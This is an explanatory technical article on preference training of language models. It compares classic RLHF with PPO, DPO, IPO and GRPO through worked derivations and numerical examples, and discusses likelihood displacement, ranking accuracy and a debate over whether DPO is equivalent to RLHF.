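# DPO, IPO and GRPO compared: training language models with and without a separate reward model

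## What a separate reward model does in preference training

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards answers that people judge to be better. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but pretraining doesn't train it to follow instructions. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its classic version, a reward model learns to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores.

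Later methods leave out parts of this arrangement. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) drop the reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the scoring but drops a different network, the critic. It is easiest to see what each method saves and gives up by comparing it with the classic pipeline. That pipeline is now only part of the work after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one component, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The classic pipeline's vocabulary and much of its mathematics still carry over to the newer methods.

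### Demonstrations and preference pairs

Three OpenAI papers developed the pipeline. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained language models against a learned reward on four tasks, and got good results in stylistic continuation from only 5,000 human comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to general instructions, and the version used to train its InstructGPT models became the standard form of the pipeline.

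The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. The later steps use two copies of the resulting model. One continues training and is called the *policy*, which means the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The other, the *reference policy*, stays frozen and is used to measure how far the policy has drifted.

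The next step is to collect *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests a polite apology, an explanation and a new deadline; the rejected one suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, which yielded six to 36 pairs per prompt.

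Preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and received detailed instructions.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward-model loss

A *separate reward model* is a function, learned from the comparisons, that scores any answer to any prompt, including answers that no labeller has read. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a small linear layer that produces a single number. It need not be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

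Labellers supply choices and no scores, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy reading of a difference in quality:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts a difference in scores into a probability; equal scores give 0.5. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability because the difference is still 1.

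Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that labellers actually made look probable under this rule. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the "winner"), $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the set. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the pair costs $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. Had the labeller picked the other answer, the cost would be 1.31 and the push on the two scores nearly three times as strong.

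The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues point out that one can therefore add any quantity that depends only on the prompt to every score without changing the preference probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their finished reward model so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. This sets an overall zero point but not one for each prompt, so if an answer to one prompt scores 2 and an answer to another scores 1, the scores alone don't show which answer is better.

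In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training data and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Because the labellers often disagreed among themselves, this is close to how well one labeller predicts another. A reward model that learns to match labellers' choices also carries over their habits. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source text and still pleased the labellers, who may have been relying on simple heuristics.

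### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No human labels enter at this point; the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here were prompts and nothing else. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

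Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy loses $0.1 \times \log 10$, or about 0.23 points of reward.

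Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the sort of text on which the reward model was trained. The second reason matters because the reward model is fitted to a finite set of comparisons, and its scores are not guaranteed to be accurate on other kinds of text. A policy trained hard to maximise those scores can produce answers that score highly but that people do not rate highly. When a higher training score comes with worse real quality, the policy has been *over-optimised*.

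The standard algorithm for the objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). An answer is a string of discrete tokens, so PPO cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters. Instead, it samples answers and raises or lowers their probability according to how their scores compare with a baseline. A score of 2 should make an answer more likely if the policy usually earns 1 on that prompt, but less likely if it usually earns 3. The difference between the score and the baseline is the *advantage*, which sets the direction and size of the update. In PPO the baseline comes from the *critic*, or value model, a second trained network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The reward model gives its score only at the end of the answer, and the critic's predictions let PPO spread the credit over individual tokens.

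A reward model scores a finished answer and stays frozen while the policy trains. A critic predicts the reward the current policy will get from a partly written answer, so it has to keep training as the policy changes. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both initialized the critic with the reward model's parameters.

PPO also limits each update. It compares a token's probability under the new policy with its probability when the answer was sampled, and stops pushing once the ratio has moved far enough in the favoured direction. Lambert's *Lecture 3* gives 10 to 20% as the typical limit. This clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch of answers, while the KL penalty limits its drift over the whole run. By Lambert's count, PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, critic, reference policy and reward model.

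Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time over those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though that gap includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against a model with supervised fine-tuning only, which is a fairer measure of what preference data and reinforcement learning added. Neither figure shows that the gain requires a separate reward model, and DPO is based on the claim that it doesn't.

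### What PPO, DPO, IPO and GRPO each need

*Offline training* uses a fixed set of answers gathered before the run, while *online training* samples new answers from the policy as it changes. The classic pipeline trains the reward model offline on stored comparisons, then trains the policy online with PPO. The reward model makes online training practical because it can score each new answer within the training loop, where waiting for a labeller would stall the run.

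DPO trains offline. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the learned score with an *implicit reward*, which is β times the log of the policy's probability for an answer over the reference policy's. The loss has no explicit KL term; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint enters through the reference policy. IPO also trains offline with this implicit reward, but its loss sets a finite target for the reward gap between the two answers in each pair. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which trains online like PPO but takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt.

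| Method | Preference pairs | Reward source | Critic | Reference policy | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (classic pipeline) | Yes, to train the reward model | Separate reward model | Yes | Yes, for the KL penalty | Yes |
| DPO | Yes, to train the policy directly | None apart from the pairs; the policy defines an implicit reward | No | Yes, inside the loss | No |
| IPO | Yes, to train the policy directly | None apart from the pairs | No | Yes, inside the loss | No |
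| GRPO | Only if its reward model trains on them | Reward model, verifier or judge model | No | Yes in the original form; optional without a KL penalty | Yes, several per prompt |

A *verifier* in the table is a program that checks an answer by rule, such as a unit test or a match with a known result. A *judge model* is a language model that grades answers in words. PPO can also take its reward from either. Lambert notes that the same reinforcement learning algorithms work with a reward model for subjective quality and with a verification function for correctness. A correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned score, so developers who use one often weaken or remove the KL penalty. Removing it also lets them drop the reference policy.

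GRPO still needs a source of rewards. It removes the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In the original *DeepSeekMath* experiments, a trained reward model scored 64 sampled answers to each question. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues says in one place that GRPO "does not require an estimated reward model", but its step-by-step protocol correctly lists the reward model's parameters among the inputs and computes a reward for every sampled answer.

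The confusion probably comes from reasoning work, where a verifier often replaces the reward model. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. Training without a reward model still requires a source of reward, and no such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice.

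The "relative" in GRPO's name refers to standardised scores, not to a ranking of the answers in a group. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. This means an answer's rank alone doesn't determine how training affects it. For example, the middle answer ranks second both in a group with scores of 9, 2 and 1 and in a group with scores of 9, 8 and 1. In the first group it falls below the mean of 4, so training makes it less probable. In the second it is above the mean of 6, so training makes it more probable.

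### Three jobs for a portable reward model

A trained reward model can be frozen and used to score text from any policy, which makes it a *portable reward model*. It was originally used to supply the reward in online training with PPO or GRPO. DPO and IPO don't need a reward model in their basic offline form, which is much of their appeal.

Another use of a reward model is evaluation. Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues chose among versions of the supervised model by reward score on held-out prompts. Validation loss got worse after one pass through the data, but further passes raised both the reward score and human ratings, so selecting by loss would have stopped training too early. A reward model can also choose among answers when the policy is in use. Lambert describes *best-of-N* sampling, in which a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks the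 highest-scoring one.

The remaining job is to score red-team outputs. Red-teaming means attacking a model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and an automated campaign can produce far more answers than people can read. A frozen reward model can sort them and judge several models by the same standard. However, its training comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, not a zero point, so any cut-off between harmful and acceptable answers needs checking against human labels. A reward model also reflects the instructions given to its labellers. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on the first set of judgements could give a high score to a helpful answer to a dangerous request.

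## DPO: fitting the policy to preference pairs

The classic pipeline fits a reward model to preference pairs and then searches for a policy that earns high reward. Rafailov and colleagues used the exact theoretical solution to this search, a formula that gives the policy maximising the KL-penalised objective for any reward function. Rearranged, the formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy. A developer can therefore replace the reward model's scores in the Bradley–Terry loss with scores computed from the policy's own probabilities. Training then works as it would for a reward model, but produces the policy.

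### The optimal policy for a given reward

The derivation starts from the classic objective with an arbitrary reward $r$. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, so it fits inside the same expectation as the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P},\,y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Because $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms then merge into one logarithm:

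$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P},\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values over all answers don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, the *partition function* $Z(x)$, makes it one:

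$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is now to minimise the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, but not on $\pi$, so we only need to minimise the divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

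The optimal policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and β is 0.1. The multipliers are $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^3$, the partition function is about 3.42, and the optimal probabilities are about 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59. C goes from the least likely answer to the most likely. With β = 1, the multipliers would be much closer together and A would remain the most likely.

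Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens. Even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, so the formula had been of little practical use for training.

### Cancelling the partition function

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

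$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward of the optimal policy, or $\hat r^*(x,y)$ for short. The second still contains the partition function, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the second term drops out:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r^*(x,y_w)-\hat r^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

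Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a reward in this form is as flexible as a free-standing score. If two reward functions differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone, they lead to the same optimal policy and the same predicted preferences. Each group of such functions contains one whose partition function equals 1, and the log-ratio can express that one exactly. In the three-answer example, subtracting $\beta\log Z$, or 0.123, from the rewards gives the three implicit rewards, −0.123, −0.023 and 0.177.

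The proof covers only what the formula can represent. Experiments are needed to tell whether a trained network's implicit reward is as accurate on new text as a separate reward model's scores.

### The loss and its gradient

To get a training loss, DPO replaces the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training and maximises the probability of the choices that labellers made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

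Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, or $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each of $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of its log-probabilities for the answer's tokens. In the following example, β is 0.1 and the reference policy favours the rejected answer.

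| Answer | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −39 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rejected | −38 | −41 | −3 | −0.3 |

The log-ratio margin is the difference between the two log-ratios, $1-(-3)=4$. Multiplying it by β gives 0.4, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.4)$, or about 0.51. At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

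The gradient shows how a training step changes the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right is a push towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the *opposite* choice. In the example it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, about 0.40. It was 0.5 when training began, and with the two log-ratios exchanged it would be 0.60. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly, relative to the reference policy, thus get larger updates, and pairs with a comfortable margin gradually stop contributing. (Readers who check the algebra should know that the appendix to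 the original paper swaps the chosen and rejected answers in this step; the main text has the signs right.)

Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters in practice. Without it, raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones could make the model's text degenerate.

β affects training mainly through this weight, by setting how quickly it falls as the margin grows. The weight falls to 0.12 when β times the margin reaches 2, which takes a margin of 20 with β = 0.1 but only 2 with β = 1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, as it does in the classic objective. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that in reinforcement learning a developer can measure the divergence on fresh samples and adjust the penalty during the run, whereas in DPO the dataset and the chosen β determine in advance which solution training aims for.

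The loss takes about four lines of code once the log-probabilities are available. Because the reference policy never changes, its log-probabilities can be computed in a single pass over the data before training. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the supervised model that wrote the answers as the reference policy. When that model is unavailable, as is often the case for public datasets, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers, so that the reference policy has at least been trained on the kind of text in the pairs.

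### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the cleanest test, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and also labelled the preference pairs. Knowing the true reward let the researchers plot how much reward each method earned at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. Across 22 runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores, so PPO's lower reward came from its optimisation, not from an inaccurate reward model.

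The researchers trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and with PPO, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. DPO's summaries won about 61% of comparisons and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell less. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The raters agreed with one another on 65% of these judgements and with GPT-4 on 67 to 70%, so GPT-4 was about as reliable a judge as another person.

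The two summarisation models then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. Both lost most of their comparisons with the reference summaries, but DPO kept its lead, with a win rate of 0.36 to PPO's 0.26, although PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts.

The evidence on dialogue was weaker because the researchers had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. They tried a publicly available one but couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it beat the base model. As a rough proxy for PPO, they used a reward model to pick the best of 128 sampled answers. With Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, DPO did as well as or better than this proxy.

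These results established that DPO worked and was far easier to run than the PPO implementations that academic groups had at the time. They could not show how DPO would compare with well-tuned PPO on larger models, and later comparisons gave different results. Lambert recalls that the paper appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. He also recalls that it took until the autumn to find good data and settings for DPO. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular.

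### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin. In the worked example, the policy could have ended up with log-probabilities of −43 for the chosen answer and −45 for the rejected one. The log-ratios would then be −3 and −7, so the margin would still be 4, and the loss and the gradient weight would be the same. But the chosen answer would be about 20 times less probable than under the reference policy.

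Logarithms make this outcome easier to reach. Suppose both answers have a probability of 0.001. Cutting the rejected answer to 0.0001 adds 2.3 to the margin and moves only 0.0009 of probability. Raising the chosen answer to 0.01 also adds 2.3 but moves 0.009, ten times as much. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues more generally that the rejected answer can dominate the optimisation, because driving its probability towards zero keeps lowering the loss, whatever happens to the chosen answer.

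Several groups have since measured the effect. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that in a half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected answers fell throughout. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both log-probabilities can fall in Pythia-410M, as probability shifts to outputs the model was already confident about.

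The preferred answer's probability should sometimes fall. In the three-answer example, B has a higher reward than A, so a labeller comparing the two would tend to choose B. But the optimal policy lowers B's probability from 0.3 to 0.24, because C is better than both. A dataset with only the pair (B, A) contains no information about C, so the DPO loss is the same whether the probability taken from B goes to a better answer or a much worse one.

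Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect *likelihood displacement*. They distinguish benign cases, in which the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, from catastrophic cases, in which it moves to much worse ones. They first tested for it with prompts that each contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single preference pair. The chosen token's probability fell at some point in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96.

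When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it moved harmlessly to other spellings of "yes". Earlier explanations had blamed such drops on limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the supervised phase. The experiment showed that none of these is necessary, since the effect also appeared in base models without supervised training. It also appeared with IPO.

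Razin and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A language model represents the text so far as a vector called the hidden embedding. It scores each token in the vocabulary by multiplying this embedding by that token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction can be very different from either vector.

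A made-up example with one dimension shows how this can happen. Let the vectors be single numbers on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding by $-1-(-2)=1$. The scores then change in proportion to each token's number, so "Never" loses 2, "No" loses 1 and "Yes" gains 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which lowers the loss, and the main beneficiary is "Yes". (In a real model the token vectors also change, which this example leaves out.)

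For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the hidden embeddings, the *centred hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle \sum_{k}h^{w}_k,\;\sum_{k'}h^{l}_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k}h^{w}_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ and $h^l_{k'}$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and the rejected answer. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. To test the measure, the researchers ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, that probability rose. The edit distance between the two answers was not a useful predictor, so superficial resemblance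 doesn't seem to be the cause.

The effect is most worrying in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, refusals ranked above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models shifted probability from refusals to answers that complied, even though nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety.

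Adding a supervised term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again beyond that, so this method discards at least 85% of the data. A simpler option, when the goal is to teach a behaviour such as refusal, is to avoid pairs of near-equivalent answers and instead contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, so displacement there may often be benign.

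Other work examines how the loss causes displacement or changes the loss to reduce it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, with ideal data, a DPO step raises an answer's probability when the answer truly wins more often than the current policy implies. Answers that never appear in the data provide no such signal, but their probabilities can still change a lot in a real network, as that of "Yes" did in the experiment above, because all answers share the same parameters. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in DPO's derivation with other measures of the distance between two policies, chosen so that the resulting loss resists displacement.

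### How often the policy ranks the chosen answer first

Another weakness is that the margin can be positive even when the policy gives the rejected answer the higher probability. A positive margin means only that the policy favours the chosen answer more than the reference policy did. For example, if the reference log-probabilities favour the rejected answer by 20 and training reduces the gap to 10, the implicit reward orders the pair correctly but the policy still ranks it wrongly.

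In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define *ranking accuracy* as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tülu-2-DPO-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT scored 40 to 42%. Answer length partly explains these low scores, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability and people tend to choose longer answers. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised the scores to 53 or 54%, barely above chance.

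They then trained three models on the Anthropic comparisons to see how DPO affects the order of each pair. In Pythia-2.8B, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order by the time the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell throughout, mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order.

This is because the policy ranks a pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is how much the reference policy favours the rejected answer in log-probability. In the worked example $c$ is 2, so the threshold is about 0.60. The loss of 0.51 is below that, and the policy ranks the pair correctly, with log-probabilities of −39 for the chosen answer and −41 for the rejected one. With $c=20$ the threshold falls to 0.13, and with $c=40$ to 0.02. Training usually stops long before the loss on such a pair gets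 that low, and by the time it did, the gradient weight on the pair would be almost zero.

A model with low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily bad, and one that classifies stored pairs well may still write poorly. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rose together with win rate early in training, while the policy was close to its starting point, but that win rate later fell as ranking accuracy continued to rise. Ranking accuracy does show how strongly a DPO-trained policy inherits its ordering of answers from the reference policy.

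### In what sense DPO matches the classic objective

The classic objective has the same inheritance built in. Applying the formula for the optimal policy to a pair of answers gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If β = 0.1, the reward gap is 0.1 and the reference log-ratio is −2, the reward contributes $0.1/0.1=1$ and the optimal log-ratio is $-2+1=-1$. The rejected answer is then about 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one under the optimal policy, down from about 7.4 times under the reference policy. Even perfect reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model would therefore produce a policy that is more likely to give the answer people like less.

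Yang, Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and the classic objective differ in such cases. By their theorem, the two are equivalent if and only if the optimal log-ratio is positive for every pair in the data. With the numbers above, this requires a reference log-ratio greater than −1. Below that, they argue, the classic method settles at its compromise of −1, while DPO keeps pushing the log-ratio up because its loss always falls as the margin grows.

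Chen and colleagues prove something that appears to contradict this. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data reflect how often people choose each answer, DPO and the classic objective have the same optimum for *any* reference policy. The example shows how. A reward gap of 0.1 means that people choose the better answer $\sigma(0.1)$ of the time, or about 52.5%. A large dataset would therefore contain this pair in both orders, with 52.5% of labels one way and 47.5% the other. Writing $m$ for the margin and $p$ for the 52.5%, the average DPO loss is

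$$-p\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

It reaches its minimum where $\sigma(\beta m)=p$, which gives $\beta m=0.1$ and a margin of 1. Adding this margin to the reference log-ratio of −2 gives −1, the same as the classic optimum, and the calculation does not depend on the sign of the result.

The disagreement comes from the labels that each side assumes. Chen and colleagues count labels in both orders, in their true proportions. In the part of their proof meant to show a divergence, Yang and colleagues count only the labels in favour of the chosen answer. This makes $p$ effectively 1, so the loss has no finite minimum and DPO pushes past the classic optimum. But this happens whatever the reference policy. With a reference log-ratio of +2, the classic optimum would be +3, and one-sided labels would drive DPO past that too. In the other half of the proof, where the two methods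 agree, Yang and colleagues treat the classic optimum as a minimum of the DPO loss, which is true only with labels in both orders. The stated condition therefore doesn't separate the cases in which the methods match from those in which they don't. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebraic substitution behind DPO holds whether the optimal log-ratio is positive or negative.

The two sides use "equivalent" differently. Rafailov et al. and Chen et al. mean that the two objectives have the same best policy, given a flexible enough model and enough representative labels. Yang et al. also want the best policy to agree with people about which answer is better. That is reasonable, but the classic objective doesn't guarantee it either, as they acknowledge when discussing RLHF.

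This concern applies in practice in one respect. Most datasets have a single label per pair, so the data for each pair are usually one-sided. A separate reward model trained on such labels has the same problem, since its loss also keeps falling as the score gap widens. IPO's finite target for each pair is one way to address it.

Yang and colleagues also report that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, their condition fails on 45.5% of pairs in a standard dataset. The reference log-ratios in that dataset have a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward term adds only 0.20 on average, so this figure is in effect the share of pairs that the reference policy already ranks wrongly. The figure also depends on the scale of the rewards. An average contribution of 0.20 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would choose the better answer 50.5%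 of the time. If people's preferences are clearer than that, the true gaps are larger and the condition fails less often.

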